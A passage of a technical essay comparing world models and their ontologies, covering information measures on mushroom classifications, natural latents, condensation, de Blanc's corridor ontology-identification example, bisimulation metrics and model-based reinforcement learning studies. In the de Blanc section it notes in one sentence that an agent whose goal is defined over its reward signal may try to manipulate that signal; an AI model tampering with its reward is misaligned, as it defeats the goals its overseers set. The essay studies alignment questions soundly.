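With these stakes, A also loses value on the earlier basket of 701 mushrooms, where it seemed almost perfect because only one mushroom was deadly. A poisoning is as bad as losing 1,000 meals, so a careful user of A leaves all 101 mushrooms in {7,8}. That user gives up 100 of the 700 available meals, while someone using B eats all 700.

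### More bits, worse decisions

Counting missing bits amounts to assuming one particular decision. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability for each category and is penalized by −log₂ of the probability given to the right one. The smallest average penalty with model A is H(H|A), or 0.25 bits. Van Rooyen shows that a source's mutual information with the state is how much it reduces the penalty on forecasts of that state. Someone who picks mushrooms by how many bits a model gives is therefore acting like this forecaster. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, find that no metric between beliefs matches the value of information to any decision-maker. This rules out the ordinary straight-line distance between someone's probabilities before and after seeing a signal.

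Rauh and colleagues give examples in which the source with more mutual information is worse for a decision. One of them can be restated with three equally common kinds of mushroom: a tasteless one worth 0 to eat, a tasty one worth +1 and a poisonous one worth −1. Leaving any mushroom is worth 0. The first source is a partition that separates the tasteless kind from the other two without error. The second is a noisy paper strip that always turns red for the poisonous kind and does so half the time for each of the others.

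The partition carries 0.918 bits about the kind of mushroom and the strip only 0.252. But the partition is worthless for deciding what to eat, because it only separates the tasteless mushrooms from the rest. Eating the tasteless ones gains nothing, and the rest are half tasty and half poisonous, so the gains and losses from eating them cancel. A green strip means the mushroom is safe. A third of all mushrooms turn the strip green and half of those are tasty, so eating only the green ones earns an average of 1/6 per mushroom tested.

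In the other example, both sources are noisy. The first carries 0.656 bits and the second 0.311, but the first gives a payoff of 3/8 and the second 1/2. Again, much of the first source's information is about a state in which every action has the same payoff. Changing the probabilities of the states would not always remove this mismatch between bits and payoff. Rauh and colleagues cite a 1975 result by Körner and Marton that a source can carry at least as many bits as another under every distribution of states and still be worse for some decision.

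Missing bits do limit the possible loss, though. Banerjee and colleagues define a version of deficiency in bits, which equals the conditional entropy when both sources are partitions. It is 0.25 for A and 0.844 for B. They prove that a small deficiency in bits guarantees a small loss on every decision with bounded payoffs. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the loss is at most √(2 ln 2 × missing bits), which is 0.59 for A and 1.08 for B. The actual worst-case losses are 0.25 and 0.75, so the bound is loose. The strip and the partition don't contradict the guarantee, because both are missing a lot of information.

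### Distances between information fields

Economists faced a similar problem when they asked whether a small change in what people know produces only a small change in what they buy. Cotter (1983), in *An Information Metric of Similarity of Expectations*, complained that economists had defined a small change in preferences or endowments, but not in information. Their models describe a person's information as an information field, which is the list of events for which the person can tell whether they happened. For a partition, these events are the unions of its cells.

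In 1971 the mathematician Edward Boylan proposed a distance between information fields. It matches each event in one field with the event in the other field that differs from it with the smallest probability, and takes the largest of these smallest probabilities. The distance is that number plus the corresponding number in the other direction. For the event "deadly", which the person can recognise, the closest event in A is wrong about one mushroom in eight, and the person's other events all have matches in A that are at least as close. B contains "deadly" exactly, but its closest event to "tasty" is wrong about three mushrooms in eight. In the other direction, the largest difference is 3/8 for both models. The Boylan distances from the person are therefore 1/8 + 3/8 = 0.5 for A and 3/8 + 3/8 = 0.75 for B.

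Allen (1983), in *Neighboring information and distributions of agents' characteristics under uncertainty*, took up the idea in economics, and Cotter credits Allen with proving that a consumer's demand varies continuously with information under Boylan's distance. Van Zandt (1993), in *The Hausdorff Metric of σ-Fields and the Value of Information*, showed that the value of information is also continuous, so the difference in value between two fields shrinks to zero as one approaches the other. Continuity helps prove that markets behave smoothly, but it doesn't guarantee that the nearer of two fields is more valuable. For example, A is nearer to the person than B but is worse for deciding what to eat.

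Meo (2020), in *An Entropy-Based Information Sharing Rule for Asymmetric Information Economies*, tried to use Boylan's distance to rank traders by how much they know, but found it unsuitable because it gave the same score to traders whose partitions had different entropies. Meo ranked them by entropy instead, which breaks the ties but is no better than Boylan's distance at reflecting what the traders want to know.

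Cotter's own distance comes closer to that. It takes a list of quantities and compares the expected value of each under the two fields. It caps each difference at 1 and weights the differences by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on down the list. Cotter uses the list to prove general properties, such as that finite partitions can approximate any information field. But whoever writes the list decides which quantities count most. If the first quantity is whether a mushroom is deadly, A's error on {7,8} gets the largest weight, while B has no error on that quantity.

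One of Cotter's illustrations happens to contain a cross-cutting pair. A bucket of water left outside in Minneapolis shows whether the temperature is below 32°F, and a thermometer shows the temperature to the nearest degree. The thermometer is far more informative for most purposes. But a reading of 32 covers everything from 31.5 to 32.5, so on a night at 31.8°F a gardener worried about frost would learn more from the bucket.

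### Restricting the family of decisions

If the worst case over all decisions gives the wrong ranking, an obvious remedy is to consider fewer decisions. The choice of family matters, because too broad a family can give a distance that is no more informative than the yes-or-no test. Gensbittel and colleagues show that when they allow games in which the players' interests needn't conflict, two information structures that don't break up into simpler ones are at distance 0 if they are equivalent and at the maximum distance, 2, if they aren't.

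A common way to narrow the family is to keep only monotone decisions, where the states have an order and a higher state favours a higher action. For example, a doctor might choose a dose by the severity of an illness. Blackwell's condition is stricter than such decisions require, and statisticians have a weaker one, the Lehmann order, for sources whose signals rise with the state. Wang uses the Lehmann order to compare sources over monotone decisions alone.

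Restricting the comparison to monotone decisions doesn't settle which mushroom model is better. If the categories are ranked from deadly through bland to tasty, eating only safe mushrooms and serving only tasty ones are both monotone decisions, since a better category always favours picking the mushroom. But B is better for the first decision and A for the second. So knowing how the person ranks the categories isn't enough to choose between the models. One also has to know whether the boundary between deadly and bland matters more than the boundary between bland and tasty.

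Someone who keeps both models and can choose between them after hearing the task will use B for eating and A for the feast, and lose nothing on either. Someone who must use one model for both tasks loses 0.125 on average with A and 0.375 with B. Wang constructs an example with the same structure from two noisy sources and a benchmark. For any single monotone decision, one of the two sources does at least as well as the benchmark. But when one source has to serve two particular decisions, the better source earns 0.3625 on average and the benchmark earns 0.4. A world model that an agent uses for everything also has to serve many decisions. Consulting both mushroom models at once would be better still, because their common refinement also refines the person's sorting and so loses nothing on any decision.

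If only one model can be used, the choice depends on how much each decision matters. Suppose the person names categories and decides what to eat equally often. With A, the loss is 0.25 for each decision. With B, it is 0.75 for naming and 0 for eating. If mistakes in eating matter c times as much as mistakes in naming, A's total loss is 0.25 + 0.25c and B's is 0.75, so B is better when c is more than 2. This is easy to judge for poisonous mushrooms, but judging it requires knowing a good deal about the person's values. In an unfamiliar domain, nobody may know enough to do this, and a bad model could look perfect if the family of decisions leaves out the one that matters.

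The best argument for the broad family is that its guarantees hold whatever the person's values are. On any decision with payoffs between −1 and 1, A loses at most 0.25, while the guarantee for B is only 0.75. Someone who has to choose a model before learning anything about its use therefore has good reason to choose A. It also makes sense to combine the two approaches by using the deficiency as a general guarantee and separately checking the few distinctions that are known to matter a great deal. A would then fail the check on {7,8} despite its better guarantee.

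But the guarantee depends on the limits on payoffs. Wang notes that without a fixed scale, anyone could make a positive loss as large as they liked by multiplying all the payoffs. In the basket of 701 mushrooms, poisoning is as bad as losing 1,000 meals, so the payoffs go far beyond −1 and the bound has to be a thousand times larger. A mislabels one mushroom, so its bound for the whole basket is 2 × 1 × 1,000 = 2,000 meals. B mislabels 300, so its bound is 600,000 meals. A actually loses 100 meals and B loses none. Leaving the whole basket in the wood would lose only 700 meals, so neither bound is any help at these stakes.

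## Two agents with the same predictions and different hidden variables

The mushroom sortings all apply to the same eight kinds, so we can see which kinds each one merges. Many models also explain observations using variables that nobody observes, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. Two such models can make identical predictions from different hidden variables. Measures of predictive accuracy cannot distinguish these models, so any remaining difference between them is in their ontologies.

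Suppose each patch in a wood grows only chanterelles or only false chanterelles, with equal probability. Each mushroom is equally likely to be sound or wormy, independently of its kind and of the other mushrooms. Alice and Bob look at two mushrooms from a patch and note the kind and condition of each. There are eight possible results, each with probability 1/8. Alice's model has one hidden variable, the kind that grows in the patch. Bob's hidden variable is the kind together with the condition of the first mushroom. Both models give all eight results the right probabilities, but Alice's variable has 1 bit of entropy and Bob's has 2. A third agent, Dan, could use the kind together with the condition of the second mushroom. He would make the same predictions as Bob, but neither of their variables refines the other, since each leaves 1 bit of the other unknown.

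Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when Alice can be certain that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob turns out to use. ("Latent" is the statisticians' word for "hidden".)

### Mediation and redundancy

Call the two observations X₁ and X₂. A hidden variable Λ mediates between them if they are independent once we know Λ:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

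For example, early rolls of a loaded die help to predict later ones only because they are evidence about the die's bias, so they don't help someone who already knows the bias. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' variables to mediate, since a model that left some of the connection between X₁ and X₂ unexplained would be unfinished.

A variable Λ is redundant if it can be worked out from either observation, X₁ or X₂, alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across a photograph because almost any small piece of the bicycle shows it.

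A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately one. A sample from any part of the container gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules at one end from those at the other. In the wood, Alice's variable is a natural latent. Bob's mediates, but it isn't redundant, because we can't tell from the second mushroom whether the first was wormy.

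The main theorem is that any variable that mediates determines any variable that is redundant. Suppose Bob's variable mediates and Alice's is redundant. Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. We can compute Alice's variable from either X₁ or X₂, so it is independent of itself given Bob's. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Alice's variable has just one possible value for each value of Bob's.

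So if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's. She can know this without inspecting Bob's model, as long as his model makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ as hers and his variable mediates between X₁ and X₂. Computing the distances between partitions, by contrast, always required knowing both partitions.

No other variable comes with this guarantee. Bob could use the observation X₁ as his hidden variable, because X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. So if Alice's variable is a function of every variable Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant. The guarantee also implies that two natural latents for the same pair of observations always determine each other.

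### A bound in bits

Exact natural latents are rare, because they need some quantity that one can read off both observations without error. The pair of variables with 1,024 values showed how fragile this is: a slip to a neighbouring value one time in a hundred destroyed all their common information. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow for errors. The redundancy error of Alice's variable, ε_red, is the larger of H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂). The mediation error of Bob's variable, ε_med, is the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know it. The theorem becomes

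H(Alice's variable | Bob's variable) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The proof takes two steps. Write A and B for the two variables, and I(A;X₁|B) for the bits that A and X₁ share once we know B. Then

H(A|B) ≤ H(A|X₁) + I(A;X₁|B)

I(A;X₁|B) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|B) + H(A|X₂)

In the second line, X₁ can be informative about A only through X₂, except for the part of A that X₂ doesn't determine. Adding the lines gives one mediation error and two redundancy errors.

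The left-hand side of the bound is again conditional entropy, the half of the variation of information that measures missing bits. It is directed, so Bob's extra distinctions don't increase it. The bound needs no translation map, since it holds for any joint distribution of the two hidden variables that fits each agent's own model. It can't be improved by much, because Alice's loss can be as large as ε_red when Bob uses one of the raw observations, and with exact mediation it is at most 2ε_red.

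### Carol's coin

Wentworth and Lorell give an example with one person, Carol, who has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. The first median is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and someone who sees only the second batch needs just 0.058 more bits on average to know it. As a check on that number, a batch of 1,000 flips leaves the first median in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range covers 6 percent of the possible biases, and each contributes up to 1 bit.

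By the theorem, H(median|bias), the uncertainty left in the median once the bias is known, is at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Because one of the two redundancy errors is zero here, the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.041 bits, and someone who knew the exact bias would guess the wrong median about one time in eighty.

The loss is much larger in the other direction. Suppose Carol rounds the bias to one of a hundred equal intervals, which takes 6.6 bits to specify. The median leaves about 5.7 of those bits unknown. The median is also not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate well. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and nearly 3 of them remain after we learn the first batch's median. The bias is a much better candidate when both batches are large. Rounding it more finely explains more of what the batches share, but makes the rounded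 value harder to recover from one batch.

The result also depends on how one divides the observations. A single roll of a die gives very little information about its bias, so the bias is far from redundant across 1,000 separate rolls. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the rolls as two batches of 500, either of which is enough to estimate the bias well.

Even a bound as small as 0.12 bits does not guarantee that Bob's variable preserves rare distinctions. If a danger occurs one time in a hundred, whether it is present has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so Bob's variable could carry no information about the danger and still satisfy the bound. The same weakness made model A look almost perfect in the basket of 701 mushrooms.

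### Condensation

A natural latent has to account for everything that the observations share. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) divides that information among many hidden variables, according to which observations each one helps to explain. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) introduces the theory with the example of an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any question asked. The notebooks should be organized so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible, regardless of how much is stored. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, that material should be written up once, in a notebook with both tags. Otherwise the clerk has to fetch it twice for a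 visitor who asks about both subjects.

In the version with probabilities, the notebooks are hidden variables, the questions are "given" variables and entropy replaces the amount of text. Eisenstat's simple score adds up the entropies of the notebooks fetched. The conditioned score allows for the fact that some notebooks always come together. If a notebook's tags include all of another's and more, the clerk never fetches the second without the first, so the second can rely on it. The conditioned score for a set of questions is therefore

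Σ H(notebook | notebooks above it)

with one term for each notebook fetched, where "above" means having all of its tags and at least one more. This total can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches that minimum for every possible set of questions.

In the wood, the two questions are what the first mushroom was like and what the second was like. Here are the conditioned scores, in bits, for three ways of arranging the notes.

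| Shared notebook | Separate notebooks | First mushroom | Second mushroom | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind (Alice) | Condition of each | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Kind and first condition (Bob) | Condition of the second | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | Kind and condition of each | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *Least possible* | | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Alice's arrangement is perfect, but Bob's wastes one bit when a visitor asks only about the second mushroom, because the shared notebook also includes the condition of the first. The score can therefore distinguish the two models, even though no test of their predictions could.

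Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same given variables correspond exactly. The correspondence is between bundles, each made up of a notebook and all those above it, rather than between single notebooks. Suppose Alice's notebook on the first mushroom records whether it is sound or wormy. Another agent marks sound chanterelles and wormy false chanterelles with a cross, and all others with a circle. The mark alone gives no information about worms. But the mark and the shared notebook, which records the mushroom's kind, together determine its condition, and Alice's two notebooks together determine the mark.

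When the scores are not perfect, the correspondence becomes a bound on conditional entropy. For two questions, the bound follows from the theorem about natural latents. An agent's excess score is the amount by which its score exceeds the least possible score. The redundancy error of a shared notebook is at most the excess score on a single question, and its mediation error is at most the excess score on both questions together. So H(Alice's shared notebook | Bob's) is at most the sum of Alice's excess scores on the two single questions and Bob's excess score on the pair.

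For Alice and Bob in the table, this is 0, and Bob's notebook does determine Alice's. With the roles reversed, it is 1 bit, which is exactly the amount of information in Bob's notebook that Alice's lacks. An agent with no shared notebook uses 1 bit more than necessary on the pair, and it lacks the 1 bit in Alice's notebook.

With more questions, information that Alice keeps in one notebook may be spread across several of Bob's with similar tags. Eisenstat's general theorem therefore uses a somewhat larger set of Bob's notebooks and bounds the entropy of Alice's bundle given that set. This is weaker than a one-to-one match between notebooks, but it still gives a directed measure of how much information in one agent's concepts is missing from the other's.

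### Where condensation falls short

Demski points out that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. For example, a staircase light with a switch at each end is on exactly when the switches are in different positions, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Any two of these three variables are independent and together determine the third, so the joint entropy of all three is 2 bits. If each variable has its own notebook, a visitor who asks about all three has to read 3 bits, where 2 would do. If all three share one notebook, a visitor who asks only about the light has to read 2 bits, where 1 would do. Every other arrangement also makes visitors read more than necessary for some question. Two agents could divide the same information among notebooks differently, and the theorem for perfect scores would not apply to either.

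The version that counts actual text has a separate problem. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70 percent of the digits are ones. Each digit carries only 0.88 bits of information, but no notebook can be shorter than 1 bit, which rules out the natural arrangement of one notebook for the 70 percent and a short one for each digit. One must either leave out the 70 percent or group digits together, and with grouping, a question about a single digit requires reading a notebook that covers several. The suggested fix is to let the top notebook supply probabilities for the others and to score them by those probabilities.

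Demski also finds the clerk artificial. Someone could rephrase several questions as one longer question, and if only retrieval counted, the best plan would then be to keep a separate notebook for every answer. Demski suggests counting storage as well. The theory also ignores how hard it is to work out an answer once the notebooks are on the desk.

Natural latents have the same problem with computation. If Bob's variable is the raw observation X₁, it determines Alice's natural latent, so H(Alice's variable | Bob's variable) is zero. The entropy is also zero if Bob's variable is an encrypted copy of X₁. A function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists in both cases, but it may be infeasible to find or run. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge part of this problem, noting that two agents would still have to discover which words refer to which natural latents.

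### Do the things people value qualify?

Suppose Alice also cares whether a patch is wild or planted, and the mushrooms look the same either way. She can add this to her hidden variable without changing any prediction, and the variable still mediates. It is no longer redundant, because neither mushroom reveals the patch's origin. If wild and planted patches are equally common, Bob may be missing one bit of what Alice cares about, even though he agrees with her on every observation. People do care about such differences, such as whether a painting is the original or a perfect copy.

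Other failures depend on the choice of observations. The condition of the first mushroom is redundant across two good looks at that mushroom, but not across two different mushrooms. A person could therefore search for observations that make a valued concept natural. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such observations exist, or that the other agent's variable mediates between them.

Wentworth calls the missing step the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that most human concepts summarize the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same concepts. The theorems would be true even if this claim about the world were false, but at least one aim of this research depends on it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* describes that aim as finding the parts of an AI system that act like a utility function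 and replacing them with the user's values, expressed in abstractions the system already has. That can work only if those abstractions are fine-grained enough to express the values.

Wentworth and Lorell have reasons for hope. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible referents before they hear the word. Researchers find apparent human concepts inside neural networks, and separately trained networks seem to have much in common. Natural latents are also the smallest variables that mediate and the largest that are redundant. A system that has to pass predictions through a narrow channel benefits from using the smallest mediator, and one that must still work after losing any single input benefits from using the largest redundant variable. Both pressures plausibly act on people and on AI systems. But the evidence is better for words like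 "cup" than for words like "dignity", and a concept can matter a lot to someone without helping either kind of system predict anything.

Readers of Demski's review raised similar doubts. One argued that almost everything of value will eventually be abstract computation, and that ideas from physics and communications engineering have no obvious bearing on how to organise it. Another asked why condensation should give any hope of interpreting AI systems. Demski replied that the theory proves that different minds would organise the same problem alike under some conditions. He took this as some evidence that they would do so more generally, and said the theory offers a framework for proving more. The questioner then asked how strong that evidence was, and complained that mathematical theories of this kind tend to rest on questionable assumptions that narrow their theorems in ways that are easy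 to miss, and to ignore how much computation is needed.

Condensation leaves room for values in the choice of questions. Demski prefers to read the given variables as questions of interest to us, rather than only as observations. If "did someone plant this patch?" is on the list, every valid set of notebooks must contain the answer, however little it helps with prediction. The question's importance makes no further difference, because a perfect condensation has the lowest possible score for every set of questions, however often visitors ask them. But the theorem compares two agents who condense the same list. If Bob's list covers only the mushrooms' appearance, he can get a perfect score without a notebook on where the patch came from.

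## A corridor that turns out longer than believed

Alice and Bob predict the same observations, so neither has a reason to replace their model. But an agent whose predictions fail may have to replace its model, and its goal may then refer to states that the new model doesn't contain. In de Blanc's small example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end, then learns that the corridor has five. Most people would say it should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, and de Blanc looks for a procedure that gives this answer automatically.

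De Blanc rejects defining the goal over the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal. This would avoid the problem, because the inputs stay the same when the model changes. But the signal is only a proxy for the changes that people want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

### Two models and two maps

De Blanc's method applies to finite state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent chooses an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent makes an observation that depends on the new state. Each action has a table T that lists the probabilities of the next state, with a column for each current state. Another table, A, lists the probabilities of the observations, with a column for each state. In the corridor the actions are "left" and "right", and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent can see whether it is at the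 left end, at the right end or somewhere between.

No exact translation exists between the two corridors, because three moves to the right take the agent from the left end to the right end of the old corridor but not of the new one. De Blanc therefore looks for the best approximate translation, which consists of two maps. The map φ turns each state of the new model into probabilities over the states of the old one. The map φ⁻¹ goes the other way, although it need not be a true inverse. We can then use φ to carry the goal over to the new model, where the utility of a state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns them.

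To judge a pair of maps, de Blanc uses each model to simulate the other. We can translate a new state into the old model, take an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with what the new model predicts for that action. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

which is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes that follow P with a code designed for Q. It is zero only if P and Q are the same, and infinite if Q rules out something that can happen under P. For two tables, we add up the divergences of their columns. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the best maps minimise

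Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where x runs over the actions and the maps in each product apply from right to left. This version follows de Blanc's description in words. The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the observation terms, and those products don't exist. For example, A₀φ gives probabilities for three observations, but φ⁻¹ needs probabilities for four squares.

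The criterion adds both directions, as the variation of information does. The first two terms measure how well the old model simulates the new one, and the last two measure the reverse. If the new model refined the old one exactly, suitable maps would make the last two terms zero, but the first two would generally stay above zero because of the new model's extra distinctions. If the goal is only to preserve the old model's distinctions, the last two terms are more useful on their own.

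### The fitted maps

De Blanc's program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that lower the total. It found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. The best result from ten runs follows, with squares numbered from the left.

| New square | Old square under φ | Chance of returning to itself under φ, then φ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.715 |
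| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0.276 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

De Blanc observes that both round trips are close to the identity, meaning that a state nearly always comes back as itself. This fairly describes the trip from the old model to the new one and back, where the end squares always return and the inner squares do so about 85 percent of the time. It overstates how often states return on the trip in the table, where the middle square usually comes back as one of its neighbours. Some loss is unavoidable on that trip because the chances of returning add up to the same total for both trips, here about 3.71, and with only four old states the total can't exceed 4.

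A step to the right from new square 2 should lead to new square 3. The map φ takes new square 2 to old square 2, the step leads to old square 3, and φ⁻¹ takes that to new square 4 with probability 0.715 and to new square 3 with probability 0.283. On this move, the mismatch adds log₂(1/0.283) = 1.82 bits to the total.

The goal is still preserved, because only the new right end maps to the old right end. That square has a utility of 1 and every other square has 0. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow to compute for large models.

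### A corridor whose ends look alike

The criterion doesn't include the goal. This does no harm in de Blanc's corridor, because the two ends look different and the agent's actions distinguish left from right.

Suppose instead that the agent has a four-square corridor with identical ends, so that it sees only "end" or "middle". Its two actions are a step towards the nearer end and a step towards the farther end. It can still cross the corridor by stepping twice towards the farther end and then once towards the nearer one. Now suppose it adopts a new model with the same structure. One pair of maps matches each square with its counterpart, and another matches each square with its mirror image. Both score exactly zero, because reflecting the corridor changes no transition or observation. But the first pair maps the goal to the right end, while the second maps it to the left end. The program's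 random starting point would determine which pair it found.

This follows from de Blanc's requirement that the maps depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anyone labels the states. The requirement is sensible, since the labels in a learned model may mean nothing. But in this corridor "right" is only a label. If the person wants the agent at the right end because there is a fire door there, the criterion can't detect that the agent has gone to the wrong place.

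A small visible difference between the ends hardly helps to distinguish the correct maps from their mirror images. Suppose a lamp flickers on 1 percent of visits to the right end and 2 percent of visits to the left. The mirror-image maps then score only 0.02 bits worse in total than the correct ones, about a ninetieth of what de Blanc's best maps lost on a single move. In a large model, where no maps fit perfectly, reversed maps would score better than the correct ones if they happened to fit slightly better elsewhere.

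### Distances built from reward

An obvious response is to put the goal into the measure. Researchers usually do this for Markov decision processes, in which the agent can see the current state and earns a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ times its size, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The value V\*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s.

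Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between states that depends on rewards:

d(s,s′) = maxₐ [ c_R·|r(s,a) − r(s′,a)| + c_T·K(P(s,a), P(s′,a)) ]

Here P(s,a) gives the probabilities of the next state, and K is the smallest total needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where each unit of probability moved from state u to state v adds d(u,v) to the total. The constants c_R and c_T weight immediate rewards and later differences. Since d appears on both sides, we start with a distance of zero between all states and apply the formula repeatedly until d settles. The resulting distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar in the sense defined earlier, with equal rewards in place of matching labels.

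With c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ, the distance limits how much the values of two states can differ:

(1 − γ)·|V\*(s) − V\*(s′)| ≤ d(s,s′)

The proof works by induction on the number of steps ahead. The values of two states differ by at most the largest difference, over all actions, in immediate reward plus discounted next value. If the bound holds for the next states, their average values differ by at most the average distance that probability must move to turn one next-state distribution into the other. The bound then holds for the current states too.

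We can compare de Blanc's two corridors by treating them as one process with no passage between its parts. Suppose each step spent at a right end earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The old right end is then closest to the new right end, at a distance of 0.25. But the old left end is closer to the second square of the new corridor (0.35) than to the new left end (0.38). The metric pairs squares that are equally far from the goal, whereas de Blanc's maps pair the left ends because they look alike.

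The two right ends both have a value of 10, so the bound would allow a distance of zero. They are 0.25 apart because the formula takes the maximum over all actions, including pointless ones. If the agent takes four steps left and then three steps right, it ends up back at the right end of the old corridor but one square short of it in the new one. Bisimulation therefore requires a closer match between the models than good planning does.

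The original metric compares only states of a single process. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, define a version for any pair of processes and prove that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. They use it to bound how much an agent loses when it transfers a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from one process to another.

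None of this solves de Blanc's problem, because the metric can be computed only when both models have rewards. I put the new model's reward at the right-hand end of the corridor myself, but the agent was trying to work out where that reward should go.

In the corridor with identical ends, the new reward could be at the left end and every square would still have a perfect match under the metric.

### Value equivalence

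Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask less of a model. They pick a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. For a policy π, the Bellman update of v is

T_π v(s) = average of [ r(s,a) + γ·v(s′) ]

where π chooses the action a and s′ is the next state. If v is what the agent expects to earn from the next state onwards, the update is what it should expect to earn from the current one. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same updates for every chosen policy and function. A model can therefore merge any states to which all the chosen functions give the same number.

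Each new policy or function can only reduce the number of acceptable models. In a five-square corridor with two actions, five linearly independent functions, together with policies that cover both actions, leave only the true model. With fewer functions, a wrong model may also be acceptable. Suppose the only function is the optimal value function for reaching the middle square. Squares 2 and 4 have the same value, and so do squares 1 and 5. A model that predicts square 2 whenever the agent will really be in 4, and square 1 whenever it will really be in 5, gives the correct updates and works for reaching the middle. If the goal later becomes the right end, the same model is useless because it predicts that no action leads there.

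Grimm and colleagues accept such models because agents have limited capacity. They prove that when models are too small to represent everything, the one that best fits the observed transitions may give wrong values even though another of the same size gives the right ones. In their experiments, agents moved between four rooms, caught a falling object and balanced a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained for likelihood, especially when the models were small. Grimm and colleagues also see value equivalence in MuZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games.

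The choice of functions matters here, as the choice of decisions did for the mushrooms. If the set includes every function that changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between states, the worst squared error in value is proportional to the square of a transport distance like Ferns and colleagues' K, as *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. For a smaller set, the transport distance gives only an upper limit on the error, so a model can be far from the truth and still have small errors on every function in the set.

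### Whether better predictions earn more reward

These measures are needed largely because accurate prediction does not reliably lead to good plans. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested 1,000 models of the pole-balancing task and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, comparing the likelihood of real transitions under each model with the reward a planner earned using it. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when the transitions came from expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when they came from the whole range of states.

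They also took one pole-balancing model and adjusted its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, to make the planner do badly without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a harmful error need not lower the likelihood, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such an error.

More recent experiments find similar gaps. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that video-generating world models with better-looking output did not necessarily help an agent complete more tasks. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a navigation model. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst planner, succeeding in 12 percent of trials, against 54 percent for the best. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took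 as input, so prediction error may not explain the difference in success.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, isolated the effect more carefully by fixing the candidate plans, running every one in a simulator, and checking which plan each model would have picked. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but significantly improved the choice of plan in only 7. In two of the combinations, the error fell by 23 percent. This closed half the gap between the model's choices and those made with the true outcomes when the task was pushing a T-shaped block, but made no difference when it was moving a cube.

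Lu and colleagues' explanation is that a planner only compares plans, so an error that raises the predicted cost of every plan by the same amount can't change which one looks best. They therefore measure the error that remains after the best shift and rescaling of the predicted costs. Reductions in this remaining error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in the choice of plan, compared with 0.61 for reductions in ordinary prediction error.

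*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration that the goal matters. In its small grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six affect the task. Wang and colleagues added noise to both relevant and irrelevant numbers in one model, and only to irrelevant ones in another. The two models' total errors were within 1 percent of each other. The planner succeeded 37 percent of the time with the first model and 97 percent with the second.

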